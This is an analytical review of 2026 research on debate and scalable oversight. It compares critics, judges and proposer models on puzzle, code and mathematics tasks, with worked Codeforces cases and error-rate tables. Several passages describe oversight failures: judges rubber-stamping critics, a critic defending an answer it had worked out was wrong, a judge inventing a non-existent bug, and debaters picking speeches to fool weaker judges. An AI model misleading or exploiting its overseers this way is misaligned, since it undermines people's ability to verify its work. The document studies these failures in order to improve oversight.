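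Participants' accounts help explain this. Many took the absence of a contradiction as support. One who had become more confident in a wrong answer had found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". A non-expert who doesn't know where to look for the rule of evidence that contradicts the answer can search for 20 minutes without finding it, and every page that agrees with part of the explanation will seem to confirm all of it.

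The second group also received a list of questions to research, written by the same model to help people evaluate its answer. One participant described looking up each item to see whether it agreed with the AI's answer, finding that it did, and accepting the answer. Opus 4.5 did something similar with the four quadrants. For the 12 questions the model got wrong, experts thought on average only 39% of the items on its list were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. Yet people who used the list didn't move further towards wrong answers than people who researched without it, though they gained measurably less confidence in right answers.

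Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. On the factual questions, participants were most accurate when they exchanged no messages with the model, and each extra message was associated with slightly lower odds of a correct answer. Harder questions probably prompted longer conversations, so the messages themselves may have done no harm. But the pattern fits a strategy of answering the questions one knows and trusting the model on the rest. This strategy can be more accurate than the person or the model alone without anyone evaluating an argument, but it offers no protection on the questions where a person needs to judge a more capable model.

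The 2026 study can't show how much of the rise in confidence came from the explanation, because every participant saw it together with the answer. A bare answer from a model that is usually right might have had much the same effect. The study also can't show how much better people would have done if they had researched the question without first seeing the model's answer, because no group did so.

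## Refuting an answer versus solving the problem again

Elasky and colleagues' third claim is that a critic helps by refuting wrong answers rather than by working out better ones. A judge with only the proposer's defence to rely on may check the answer against the proposer's own rule, so it needs something from outside that defence. A critic could supply either another answer or a reason the proposer's answer fails.

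### What each role gives the judge

A second solver gives the judge a rival answer. In the toy task of finding the largest number in a list, it would write its own program, perhaps one that starts from the first number in the list instead of from zero. The judge must then work out whether the difference between the two programs matters, since two different programs can both be right. If a problem has only one right answer, at least one of two different answers must be wrong, but the judge still has to find out which, and both may be wrong.

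A falsifier gives the judge a reason to reject the answer, such as the list −3, −1, and the judge can check it without trusting the critic. The falsifier doesn't need a working program of its own.

This distinction concerns what the judge receives. A critic that sends a refutation may still have solved the problem privately, noticed an input on which its program and the proposer's disagree, and passed on only that input. Elasky and colleagues had their critics assess the proposer's answer without offering a competing one, so the critics were falsifiers by design. How they reached their verdicts is less clear, because the review of the transcripts counts both solving the problem independently to compare answers and building a counterexample as "verification".

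### One failing input is enough

Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Falsify?*, give a formal definition of a counterexample. A claim consists of conditions H and a proposition P, and it is true if P holds for every input that meets the conditions:

for every x, if H(x) then P(x)

A counterexample to a claim is an input that meets the claim's conditions but for which its conclusion is false. For a program, it is an input within the limits stated in the problem for which the program does not give the right output.

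A correct program must work on every permitted input, so one counterexample is enough to refute it. Passing tests doesn't prove it correct. If a program fails on one permitted input in 1,000, then 100 random tests will miss the fault about 90% of the time. Similarly, when a critic searches for a fault and finds none, its agreement is only as reliable as its search. The judge can check a critic's objection directly, but it has to take an endorsement largely on trust, as it does the proposer's defence.

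Checking an objection still takes some work, because the judge needs the right output for the input in question. Unlike Sinha and colleagues, a judge that assigns rewards has no correct program to consult. If the input is small enough, the judge can work out the output itself, which is a reason to prefer small counterexamples. Elasky and colleagues recommend rewarding critics for finding them.

### Codeforces problem 1098_C

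The main worked example in the May 2026 paper comes from Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests. The program receives two numbers, n and s, and must build a tree of n points in which every point except the root has a parent. A point's subtree consists of the point and everything below it. The sizes of all n subtrees must add up to s, and the largest number of children any point has must be as small as possible. If no such tree exists, the program should print "No".

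The total is smallest when every other point is a direct child of the root. The root's subtree then contains n points and the other n − 1 subtrees contain one each, so the total is n + (n − 1) = 2n − 1. The proposer, Qwen3.5-122B, wrote a program whose only lower-bound check is whether s < n. With three points the total can only be 5 or 6, so the input n = 3, s = 3 should give "No". The program prints "Yes" and a tree with subtrees of sizes 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. The program passed only four of ten hidden tests.

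Qwen3.5-35B accepted the program when judging without a critic. It traced the problem's three sample inputs and one easy case with two points, and found nothing wrong. One sample includes an impossible total, 42 with four points, but that total is too large, so it didn't test the program's faulty lower limit.

After the debate, the same judge tried n = 3, s = 3, followed the program to its output, added up the subtree sizes and rejected the program. Elasky and colleagues say the critic supplied this check and the judge carried it out. In the full transcript, however, the critic's official verdict was that the program was correct. The critic had tried n = 2, s = 2, on which the program fails, and recorded "Yes" as the right output. While preparing its first speech, it worked out that the minimum sum was 2n − 1 and that this input should give "No", but it kept defending the program because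 its instructions forbade changing sides. That reasoning appeared in the speech, and the judge appears to have read it. The judge ruled that the proposer and the critic were both wrong.

The leaked formula served the purpose of a falsifier's reason, because the judge could rederive it and see from it which inputs were worth testing. But the critic was arguing for acceptance, and the judge built the counterexample itself, so the case is weak evidence that critics act as falsifiers.

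The paper's other success story, the puzzle with the four quadrants, has the same problem. This time there was a critic, which compared the grid with the third worked example and found that the repeated bottom-right quadrant didn't match. It dropped this objection because it couldn't say what the quadrant should contain instead, and endorsed the wrong grid. In effect, the critic applied a second solver's standard and discarded a good reason to reject the answer. The judge returned to this objection, concluded that the input appears only once in each worked example's output, and rejected the grid with 70% confidence. Some doubt was reasonable, because a pattern in five examples is weaker grounds for rejection than a failing input.

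### Giving the judge a second answer

If a critic helps mainly because it makes another attempt at the problem, a second proposer should help about as much. Elasky and colleagues tested this on code with two consultants from the same model. Each consultant wrote and defended its own program without seeing the other's, and the judge ruled on both.

With Qwen3.5-122B as consultant and Qwen3.5-35B as judge, the second consultant raised macro-F1 by 0.021, which is not statistically significant (95% interval −0.015 to +0.056). With the weaker pair, Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, macro-F1 fell by a statistically significant 0.056. A critic raised the first pair's macro-F1 by 0.140.

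So the critic's benefit doesn't come simply from more computation or more text. The experiment is a weaker test of solving the problem again, because neither consultant mentioned the other's program and nobody showed the judge where the programs differed. The scores also cover both consultants' programs, so the judge wasn't evaluating the same set of answers as before. Elasky and colleagues call the results preliminary.

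In the February 2026 study, Elasky and Nakasako had two proposers, both copies of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, write programs for BigCodeBench+, a collection of Python tasks, and then argue with each other over two rounds. The smaller GPT-5-nano could accept both programs, one or neither.

| What the judge read | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| The two programs alone | 30% |
| The programs and separate defences | 39% |
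| The programs and a debate between the proposers | 90% |

When both programs were wrong, the judge's accuracy was 62% after separate defences and 11% after a debate. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge gave when shown only the programs, and 76% of those changes were for the worse. At the time, Elasky and Nakasako thought this happened because judges readily assumed that one of two confident proposers must be right.

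The May 2026 paper identifies faulty tests and ambiguous instructions as the cause instead. One task asks for a series covering a range of dates, including both ends. The range from 1 to 10 January therefore has ten days, but the test required nine. Both proposers wrote programs that returned ten, the judge accepted both, and both failed the test. The two acceptances were recorded as false, although the judge had read the task correctly. A new audit found problems in 646 of the 1,140 tasks.

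Faulty tests probably inflated all three rates, but they are unlikely to explain most of the jump from 30% to 90%. Suppose that the judge accepts 90% of genuinely right programs when it sees the programs alone. It accepted only 30% of the programs that the tests failed, so at most a third of those can have been right. Even if the debate led it to accept every one of them, it must also have accepted at least 85% of the genuinely wrong programs to reach 90% overall. (This assumes that the judge recognises the wrongly failed programs as easily as other right ones, which may not hold when the instructions are ambiguous.)

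The two accounts also differ on the data. The May paper attributes the 90% figure to the original BigCodeBench, while the February post reports results on a version that Elasky and Nakasako had already cleaned. So credulity remains a good explanation for much of the rise.

These results are evidence against giving a judge a rival answer and letting the two proposers argue, but they don't show that a falsifier would have done better. In the same study, debate between one proposer and one critic did worse than consultancy in five of eight comparisons.

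### A critic trained to solve

*MADA-RL* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) trains critics explicitly as second solvers. Three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, called generators, each answer a mathematics problem. Three critics then read the problem and all three answers, and each writes a new answer. The rewards come from an answer key, not a judge.

The researchers wanted critics to be right where the generators were wrong, so they compared each critic with the generators:

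critic's advantage = 2 × (critic's correctness − share of generators that were right) + length term

Correctness is 1 or 0, and the length term favours short answers. Ignoring length, a right critic gets +2 if all three generators were wrong, +1.33 if one was right, and 0 if all three were right. A wrong critic gets 0 if all three were wrong and −2 if all three were right.

This formula would give no reward to a critic that only refutes answers. If all three generators are wrong, a critic that spots the mistake but can't find the right answer gets 0, the same as one that repeats the mistake.

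Across five sets of mathematics problems, the trained system averaged 41.9%, compared with 39.9% for the untrained model in the same arrangement. The trained critics corrected the generators' consensus on 19.6% of questions, while other models in the critic's role did so on 16.9% to 19.3%. When Pulici and colleagues replaced the special advantage with GRPO's ordinary one, accuracy fell by 0.8 points, a statistically insignificant drop. Accuracy fell much further without the second round of answers, with the trained generators averaging 36.7%.

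A model that sees other attempts before trying again can therefore produce more right answers. But a judge without an answer key would still have to choose which answer to accept, and this training doesn't reward a critic for helping it choose.

### When refuting requires solving

Refuting an answer differs most from solving the problem again when the answer is a program, because a critic can refute a program by solving one small case. In a tree problem with three points, for example, there are only two possible tree shapes, however hard the general problem is. Many other answers can't be refuted this way.

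In their 2026 experiments on debate training, Kenton and colleagues told the judge and the critic that only the final answer to a mathematics problem counted. They point out that finding a flaw in the reasoning is then not enough to reject the answer, which may still be right, as it was for the concave sequence. The critic may have to derive the correct answer independently to know whether the proposer's is wrong. Kenton and colleagues consider this much harder than finding a local error, and think debate loses part of its theoretical advantage as a result.

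How much of the problem the critic must solve depends on the kind of answer. The critic can test a proposed solution to an equation by substituting it. If the proposer says that the largest possible value of some quantity is 10, one case with the value 11 refutes this, even if the critic doesn't know the true maximum. But if the proposer says 12 and the truth is 11, no single case can refute the answer. The critic has to prove that the quantity can't reach 12, which may be most of the work of solving the original problem.

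The puzzles fall in between. A critic that doesn't know the full rule can still reject a grid that breaks a pattern found in every worked example, as the judge did with the repeated quadrant. When a wrong grid breaks no such obvious pattern, the critic has to infer the rule, which means solving the puzzle.

### When a counterexample is harder to find than a solution

Even when the answer is a program, finding an input that makes it fail can be the hard part of refuting it. Codeforces contestants can "hack" one another's programs by submitting inputs that break them. *CodeHacker* (2026), which automates these attacks, describes finding a successful hack as "often no easier than solving the original problem itself".

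Sinha and colleagues measured this with a benchmark called REFUTE. It contains 324 wrong programs submitted to Codeforces contests between January 2024 and January 2025, each for a different problem. A model reads the problem and the wrong program, then writes a short script that prints an input. The model succeeds if the input is valid and the wrong program's output differs from that of a known correct program.

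| Model | Problems it could solve (estimate) | Programs refuted | Refuted when shown a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 48.7% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 5.8% | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.6% | 4.6% | 2.2% |

The last column shows how the models did when they were given a correct program, which is what a perfect second solver would supply. Seeing one barely helped o3-mini, and two of the other models did worse. Refuting an answer seems to be a separate skill that doesn't come automatically with a solution. Sonnet could solve about a seventh as many problems as o3-mini but refuted about half as many programs, which also suggests that the two skills are separate.

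A correct program was more useful when the models could run it. In another test, they wrote code that generated random inputs and searched for one on which two programs gave different outputs. DeepSeek-V3 refuted 15.1% of the wrong programs when it compared them with the known correct one, but only 4.0% when it had to write the comparison program itself. When the models used their own programs, an average of 35% of searches ended with a false counterexample, and errors in the model's own program caused 86% of those. A falsifier that relies on its own solution can therefore give the judge false objections that come from mistakes in that solution.

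The gap between solving and refuting in REFUTE comes partly from how Sinha and colleagues built it. They preferred programs that had passed every official test until another contestant broke them, and they removed those that random inputs could easily break. The typical program had passed 17 tests before failing. Wrong answers from a policy in training will often be easier to refute, like the 1098_C program, which failed most of its tests. The solve rates are also estimated from contest ratings, not measured on these problems.

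All four models date from early 2025 or before, so a success rate below 10% is weak evidence about the best critics available now. Researchers can also train the skill directly. *Learning to Disprove* (2026) describes a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical claims and write them in a formal language that a computer can check. On 1,058 problems from four textbooks of counterexamples, the model substantially outperformed existing models.

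### Critics from the same model

Elasky and colleagues used the same model as proposer and critic in every pairing they tested. This is a serious weakness when the critic acts as a second solver, because the two may make the same mistakes. If two solvers are each wrong on 30% of problems, both will be wrong on only 9% if their errors are independent, but on 30% if they always fail on the same problems. In the latter case, the second solver's agreement is no further evidence that an answer is right.

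Shared blind spots affect a falsifier differently. They make it more likely to miss a fault, but a failing input refutes an answer just as well when it comes from another copy of the model that made the mistake. Claude Opus reviewed the transcripts and found that 85% to 100% of the critics that endorsed wrong answers had accepted the proposer's framing of the problem, as the critic of the sweets problem did.

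The judge can share the blind spot too. If all three models misread the instructions, the judge will work out the wrong expected output and may dismiss a valid counterexample. Kenton and colleagues also used a judge and a policy with similar designs and training data, and they note that this differs from people overseeing a superhuman system. Neither group compared critics from different developers under otherwise equal conditions, so it is unknown how many more errors a critic from another developer would catch.

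### Better at checking than at solving

People use critics in the hope that models are better at checking answers than at producing them. Elasky and colleagues found that they were in all five pairings, though the critic helped the judge in only three. The models solved 60% to 74% of the problems alone and gave the right verdict on 76% to 91% of answers as critics.

| Proposer and critic, judge | Solves alone | Right verdicts as critic | Judge's right verdicts, answer only | Did debate help? |
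|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 90.9% | 75.8% | Yes |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 78.1% | 63.0% | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 89.4% | 78.3% | Yes |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 79.8% | 83.3% | No |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 76.4% | 74.9% | No |

The model's solve rate is also the share of the proposer's answers that were right, so a critic that agreed with every answer would score the same as the solve rate. The gap between the first two columns of figures therefore equals the wrong answers the critic rejected minus the right answers it rejected, as a share of all answers. This gap measures how useful the critic's rejections are, but it does not account for the judge.

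The judge may already be able to make the same distinctions as the critic. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was 12 points better at checking than at solving, but the smaller judge, working alone, gave more correct verdicts than the critic. Copying the critic's verdicts would not have made the judge more accurate, though a specific counterexample could still have helped.

The gap is still somewhat informative. The three pairings in which debate helped have the largest gaps, 16 to 28 points, compared with 11 and 12 for the other two. A large enough gap might therefore predict success, and five pairings are too few to rule that out. A further experiment shows more clearly why the gap alone isn't enough to predict how much debate helps. Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with Qwen3.5-122B and left the answers and critiques unchanged. The critic's gap stayed at 16 points, but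 the macro-F1 gain from debate over consultancy shrank from 0.140 to 0.033 because the stronger judge needed less help.

A critic must also give the judge a reason to accept its verdict, which can be hard even when the critic knows that an answer is wrong. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic on a fixed set of solutions, using the correct labels. It learned to classify the solutions accurately, but improved only slowly when its reward depended on convincing a weaker judge of the correct verdict. The researchers suspect that the judge changed its verdicts too rarely or that those verdicts were too noisy.

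The figures from the five pairings also bear on whether critics can help with problems they can't solve. The same model played both roles, so every wrong answer came from a problem the model had just failed to solve. The critics still rejected between 47% and 78% of those answers, as one would hope from a falsifier.

A second solver could also catch wrong answers, either by solving the problem correctly or by reaching a different wrong answer. But it would reject right answers whenever its own attempt went wrong, as the judges in *Variation in Verification* often did on hard problems. On the puzzles, the critics rejected only 1% to 3% of right answers, although the models failed to solve nearly two fifths of the puzzles. This suggests that the critics weren't simply solving each puzzle again and comparing grids, but a critic inclined to agree with the proposer would also reject few right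 answers. A better test would measure how many wrong answers a critic catches on problems that it never solves in many attempts.

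## Does a critic make the judge reject more wrong answers?

A critic's objections affect training only if they change the judge's verdicts. To see whether they do, Elasky and colleagues tested their five pairs of models, two on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and three on CodeContests+, a collection of programming contest problems with hidden tests. The code judges could solve 52% to 65% of their problems alone, and the puzzle judges could solve a far smaller share of theirs.

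The main comparison is between open consultancy, where the proposer defends its answer unopposed, and full proposer-critic debate.

| Proposer and critic, judge | Task | Problems | Macro-F1, consultancy | Macro-F1, debate | Change (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 120 | 0.766 | 0.906 | +0.140 (+0.061 to +0.227) |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 119 | 0.615 | 0.773 | +0.157 (+0.062 to +0.258) |
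| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 976 | 0.692 | 0.833 | +0.140 (+0.105 to +0.178) |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 975 | 0.777 | 0.791 | +0.014 (−0.009 to +0.037) |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 988 | 0.741 | 0.739 | −0.002 (−0.034 to +0.031) |

Debate clearly helped three of the judges. The puzzle intervals are wide because there were few puzzles, and the true gain on them could be 6 points or more than 20. The May 2026 paper makes about 30 comparisons without correcting for their number, but the three gains remain significant under a standard correction across these five pairs. For the other two pairs, the experiment could reliably detect only gains of at least about 3 to 5 points, so a small benefit is still possible.

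### How many wrong answers the judges stopped accepting

Nearly all of the improvement over consultancy came from a drop in false acceptances. As a share of all verdicts, they fell from 18.3% to 8.3% for Gemini, from 27.7% to 18.5% for Opus and from 16.0% to 8.7% for the larger Qwen pair. False rejections changed by less than two percentage points.

These figures understate the effect because most of the answers were right, and the judge could not falsely accept those. The table below divides the number of errors of each type by the number of answers on which the judge could have made that error. These rates are not in the paper but come from its error counts, and they are approximate because some runs covered slightly different problems.

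| Judge and task | Right answers accepted, consultancy → debate | Wrong answers accepted, consultancy → debate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 99% → 100% | 49% → 22% | 0.50 → 0.78 |
| Opus 4.5, puzzles | 96% → 99% | 70% → 47% | 0.26 → 0.52 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 95% → 95% | 61% → 33% | 0.34 → 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 93% → 95% | 42% → 42% | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 84% → 89% | 38% → 43% | 0.46 → 0.46 |

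The critic cut the false acceptance rate by a third for Opus and by more than half for Gemini, without reducing how many right answers they accepted. But the best of these judges still accepted more than a fifth of the wrong answers, and Opus accepted nearly half.

### Compared with a judge that reads only the answer

Using consultancy as the baseline favours the critic, because the proposer's defence had already made some judges accept more wrong answers. A developer deciding whether to add a critic would more likely start with a judge that reads only the answer. The matching comparison is between that judge and the same judge given one critique, with no further argument.

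The critic appears about as useful as before when measured by macro-F1. With the critic, macro-F1 rises by 0.185 for the larger Qwen pair, 0.177 for Gemini and 0.140 for Opus, with no significant change for the other two. The error rates, derived in the same way, lead to a different conclusion.

| Judge and task | Right answers accepted, answer only → one critique | Wrong answers accepted, answer only → one critique | Youden's J |
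|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 84% → 100% | 41% → 24% | 0.43 → 0.76 |
| Opus 4.5, puzzles | 65% → 99% | 40% → 49% | 0.25 → 0.50 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 94% → 95% | 65% → 30% | 0.29 → 0.65 |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 95% → 95% | 40% → 46% | 0.54 → 0.49 |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 79% → 82% | 32% → 32% | 0.46 → 0.50 |

Only the larger Qwen pair fits the claim that a critic mainly helps the judge reject wrong answers. Its false acceptance rate fell by more than half, and it accepted right answers about as often as before.

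With Opus, the critic did the opposite. The judge's false rejections dropped from 25 to 1, while its false acceptances rose from 19 to 23. Gemini's false rejections dropped from 13 to none and its false acceptances from 16 to 11, so most of the errors that disappeared were false rejections. As rates, the two improvements are about equal, at 16 and 17 points. (Some of the initial answers differed between the two Gemini runs, so the critic may not deserve all the credit.)

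The likely reason is that these judges had been rejecting correct grids whose rule they couldn't work out. The Opus critic endorsed 79% of the answers it saw and explained why, which gave the judge a rule to follow. The proposer's own defence also did this, but the critique was much more informative. The defence had raised Opus's acceptance of right and wrong answers by about 30 points each, while the critique raised it by 33 points for right answers and 9 for wrong ones.

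Wrong answers made up 29% of the answers the Opus judge accepted without a critic and 24% with one, and J doubled. For training, this is a clear improvement if the errors are random. It might not be if the extra wrong answers share a feature that the policy can learn, and nobody has checked whether they do.

The paper reports the Opus reversal in its appendix, but says in its discussion that the largest gains come from rejecting wrong answers. This is true of all three pairs only when the comparison is with consultancy.

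### A better critic and a judge that checks

Elasky and colleagues give two conditions to explain why three pairs benefited and two didn't. The critic has to be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. To measure checking, they had Claude Opus read transcripts of correct verdicts and record whether the judge had done any work of its own, such as tracing the program on an input.

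The critic's macro-F1 in the table was calculated from the paper's counts of the critic's verdicts. Each range covers either the two arrangements without a critic or the two with one.

| Judge and task | Macro-F1, judge with answer only | Macro-F1, critic | Macro-F1, judge with one critique | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, puzzles | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 78–88% | 91–100% |
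| Opus 4.5, puzzles | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 98–100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, code | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 94–99% | 97–98% |
| gpt-oss-20B, code | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 67–82% | 16–31% |
| Qwen3-4B, code | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 61–67% | 25–53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic beat the judge by 12 to 20 points and the judge nearly always checked. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often once a critic was present. The reviewer read only 51 to 89 transcripts for each code figure, so these figures are uncertain by 10 points or more. The drop for gpt-oss-20B is far larger.

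The judge's ability to solve the problems doesn't explain why a critic helped some judges and not others. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight and gained a lot, while gpt-oss-20B could solve 59% of its programming problems and gained nothing.

The explanation is plausible but loosely tested. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether a critic needs both. The paper also describes the null results as failures to use the critic's signal. That description doesn't fit the gpt-oss pair very well, because copying that critic's verdicts would have lowered the judge's macro-F1 from 0.79 to 0.73.

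Elasky and colleagues recommend measuring both conditions on a small labelled sample before using a critic to assign rewards. This is sensible advice for code. For research proposals, someone would first have to decide which proposals in the sample were good, and people want a critic because that decision is difficult.

### Problem 392_A

The paper illustrates the failure to check with a debate between two copies of gpt-oss-120B. Codeforces problem 392_A concerns a grid of points and a circle of radius n around the origin. The task is to find the fewest points to block so that no path of unit steps leads from a point on or inside the circle to a point outside it. The examples give 4, 8 and 16 for radii of 1, 2 and 3. The proposer's program prints four times the smallest power of two that is at least n, which matches all three examples.

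Elasky and colleagues say that the critic correctly objected that the program fails when n is 0, and that the judge dismissed the objection by inventing a special case that isn't in the code. The full transcript in their paper contradicts this. The submitted program does have a special case for 0, as the judge said, and it prints 1, the correct answer. The critic was objecting to a different program, not the submitted one, that prints 4 × n.

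The program is wrong for a different reason. At radius 4 it prints 16, which is too few. One quarter of the circle contains five pairs of neighbouring points with one point on or inside the circle and the other outside it:

- (0, 4) and (0, 5)
- (1, 3) and (1, 4)
- (2, 3) and (2, 4)
- (3, 2) and (4, 2)
- (3, 1) and (4, 1)

Rotating these gives 20 pairs that share no points, and each pair needs at least one blocked point. A contestant's brute-force program, posted as *CF 392A Blocked Points*, also gives 20.

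Nobody in the debate tried radius 4. In its last speech, the critic accepted the proposer's formula as proved. The judge tested radius 10 but took the "expected" answer of 64 from the same formula, so the test couldn't show that the formula was wrong.

The case is therefore a good example of frame inheritance, where a judge checks an answer against the proposer's own rule. The judge didn't ignore a valid counterexample, because the critic never offered one. This judge's low checking rates are based on many other transcripts, so one misdescribed example doesn't overturn them. But some of the paper's descriptions of examples came from the same automated review that produced those rates.

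### Checking the critic or copying it

In the three pairs that benefited, the judge's macro-F1 with a critique was almost the same as the critic's own, as expected if the judge were copying the critic's verdict. In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judges were probably "just rubber stamping", even though the judges had been told to verify everything themselves. They based this on how the judge's recall changes when the critic is wrong.

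| Proposer and critic, judge | Judge's recall when critic is right | Judge's recall when critic is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.903 | 0.564 |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.875 | 0.466 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.775 | 0.522 |

Recall is the share of a class of answers that the judge classifies correctly, but the post doesn't specify whether that class is right answers, wrong answers or both. In each case, a judge that only copied the critic would score 1 in the first column and 0 in the second. These judges disagreed with a mistaken critic about half the time, so "rubber stamping" overstates how much they deferred to it.

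Some of the drop must also come from the problems themselves, because a critic tends to be wrong on hard problems, where the judge would do badly anyway. Elasky and colleagues don't report a useful control, the same judge's verdicts on the same answers without the critique.

The reviewer found that the larger Qwen judge did its own checking in 97% to 98% of correct verdicts with a critic present. But those figures record only whether the judge did some work, which may have been tracing the input that the critic suggested. This is how a falsifier should help when it has found a real fault, but a critic that has endorsed a wrong answer gives the judge a list of tests that the answer passes.

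If a judge only copied the critic's verdict, a developer could drop the judge and use that verdict as the reward. Scalable oversight leaves the final judgment to the weaker model because the stronger one may not be trustworthy, and a judge that copies the critic gives no protection against a misleading critic.

Blind spots shared by a judge and critic from the same developer may add to the problem. A commenter on the June post pointed out that the judge may also understand a related critic more easily. Elasky and colleagues thought shared blind spots were more likely and said they would test pairs from different developers within days, but in each of the paper's five pairs, the judge and critic come from the same developer.

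Another LessWrong post, *debate with self play best of n optimization*, does use models from different developers, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini as debaters and weaker open-weight models as judges. It tests what happens when debaters pick their best speech out of several, a substitute for training that takes less compute. In some cases, choosing among ten speeches was enough for debaters to fool the judge. This is a warning about optimising debaters, but it doesn't show how a critic from another developer compares with a related one.

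### One critique is usually enough

The two rounds of rebuttal after the critique changed very little. Judges gave the same verdict with and without the rebuttals on 99% of the puzzles for Gemini and 94% for Opus, and on 96% of the programming problems for the larger Qwen pair. Macro-F1 changed by at most 0.013.

The smallest judge, Qwen3-4B, was the exception. After reading the rebuttals, it changed 104 verdicts from rejection to acceptance and only 28 the other way. Its macro-F1 on code barely changed, because many of the newly accepted answers were right, but its false acceptance rate rose from 32% to 43%. The proposer's defence had also made this judge more likely to accept answers.

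The rebuttals also make debate more expensive. Excluding the proposer's initial answer, a full debate cost about $1.55 per puzzle with Opus and $0.49 with Gemini, compared with about $0.76 and $0.13 for a single critique and verdict. Elasky and colleagues therefore suggest having a critic check the answer once and giving the judge both the answer and the critique.

Their design may have made rebuttals less useful. Neither side could change its position, so a critic that found a fault during the debate had to keep defending the answer, as happened with the tree problem, 1098_C. The models also had no training in debate. The authors limit their conclusion to verdicts from untrained models and leave open whether rebuttals would be worth having in training.

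### A stronger judge and a simpler prompt

The critic's benefit also depends on how good the judge is without it, as the rerun of the larger Qwen pair with Qwen3.5-122B as judge showed. Elasky and colleagues tried each judge with both the original prompt and the simpler one, on the same answers and speeches. The simpler prompt left out instructions to:

- trace the program on at least one example
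- treat the proposer's defence as biased
- reject a program only if it could show a failing input
- lean towards acceptance when in doubt

| What the judge read | 35B judge, original prompt | 35B judge, simpler prompt | 122B judge, original prompt | 122B judge, simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 0.661 | 0.746 | 0.801 | 0.788 |
| Open consultancy | 0.692 | 0.774 | 0.805 | 0.820 |
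| One critique | 0.846 | 0.847 | 0.847 | 0.846 |
| Full debate | 0.833 | 0.847 | 0.837 | 0.839 |
| Gain from debate over consultancy | 0.140 | 0.073 | 0.033 | 0.019 |
| Gain from one critique over answer only | 0.185 | 0.101 | 0.046 | 0.057 |

Each change reduced the critic's benefit, and with both, debate's gain over consultancy was no longer statistically significant. The gain from one critique over the answer alone remained significant in every case. The paper treats 7.3 points, about half the headline figure, as the more robust estimate of debate's advantage with the weaker judge.

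With one critique, the score is almost identical in all four columns, and just below the critic's own 0.86. Stronger judges did no better, though they should have if they were combining their own findings with the critic's. This again suggests that the critic's verdict largely determined the outcome. The 122B judge is also the same model as the critic, so it may have had little to add.

Elasky and colleagues meant the prompt's instructions to make the judge more careful, and were surprised by their effect. They concluded that the instructions led the judge to reject right answers by inventing faults. The judge did this in one debate about problem 1154_E. Both debaters correctly said the program was right, but the judge overruled them, claiming there was a bug in how the code handles the start of a row. The line above the supposed bug prevents it.

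The simpler prompt must also have led the judge that read only the answer to accept fewer wrong answers, so invented faults can't be the whole explanation. By the published error counts, this judge wrongly rejected right answers in 4.7% of its verdicts under the original prompt. Eliminating all of those errors would have raised its macro-F1 from 0.66 to about 0.71, but the simpler prompt raised it to 0.75.

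A likely cause is the prompt, which told the judge to reject a program only if it had an input that made the program fail, and to accept when in doubt. A judge working alone had to find that input itself, while a judge with a critic could use one the critic found. If this is the cause, some of the critic's apparent benefit came from a prompt that made it hard for a judge to reject programs on its own.

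A simpler prompt lowered the gpt-oss-20B judge's scores in all four arrangements, partly because the judge more often failed to give its verdict in the required format. Debate still gave this pair no significant gain. Elasky and colleagues didn't rerun the puzzles with either change, so we don't know how much of the Gemini and Opus gains would remain.

### The June results on mathematics

In June 2026, Elasky and colleagues extended their experiments to mathematics problems, using the same three pairs of models they had used for code. They report that debate helped in five of the eight combinations of models and task, up from three of five. However, both new successes depend on using consultancy as the baseline.

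| Proposer and critic, judge | Problems | Answer only | Open consultancy | One critique | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 738 | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 721 | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 745 | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The proposer's defence lowered scores substantially in mathematics, so almost anything that offset it would look helpful. For the gpt-oss pair, debate scored 6.4 points higher than consultancy but 0.4 points lower than the answer alone. A developer with this judge would have done as well by removing the defence and not using a critic. The smallest judge did 5 points worse with a full debate than with the answer alone.

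Of the three new combinations, only the larger Qwen pair beat its answer-only score, by 6.8 points with one critique and 4.9 with a full debate. Compared with showing the judge only the answer, a single critique clearly raised macro-F1 in three of the original five combinations and probably in one of the three new ones. That is a better result than in the February 2026 experiments, where Elasky and Nakasako found that judges did at least as well with only the answers as with either debate or consultancy.

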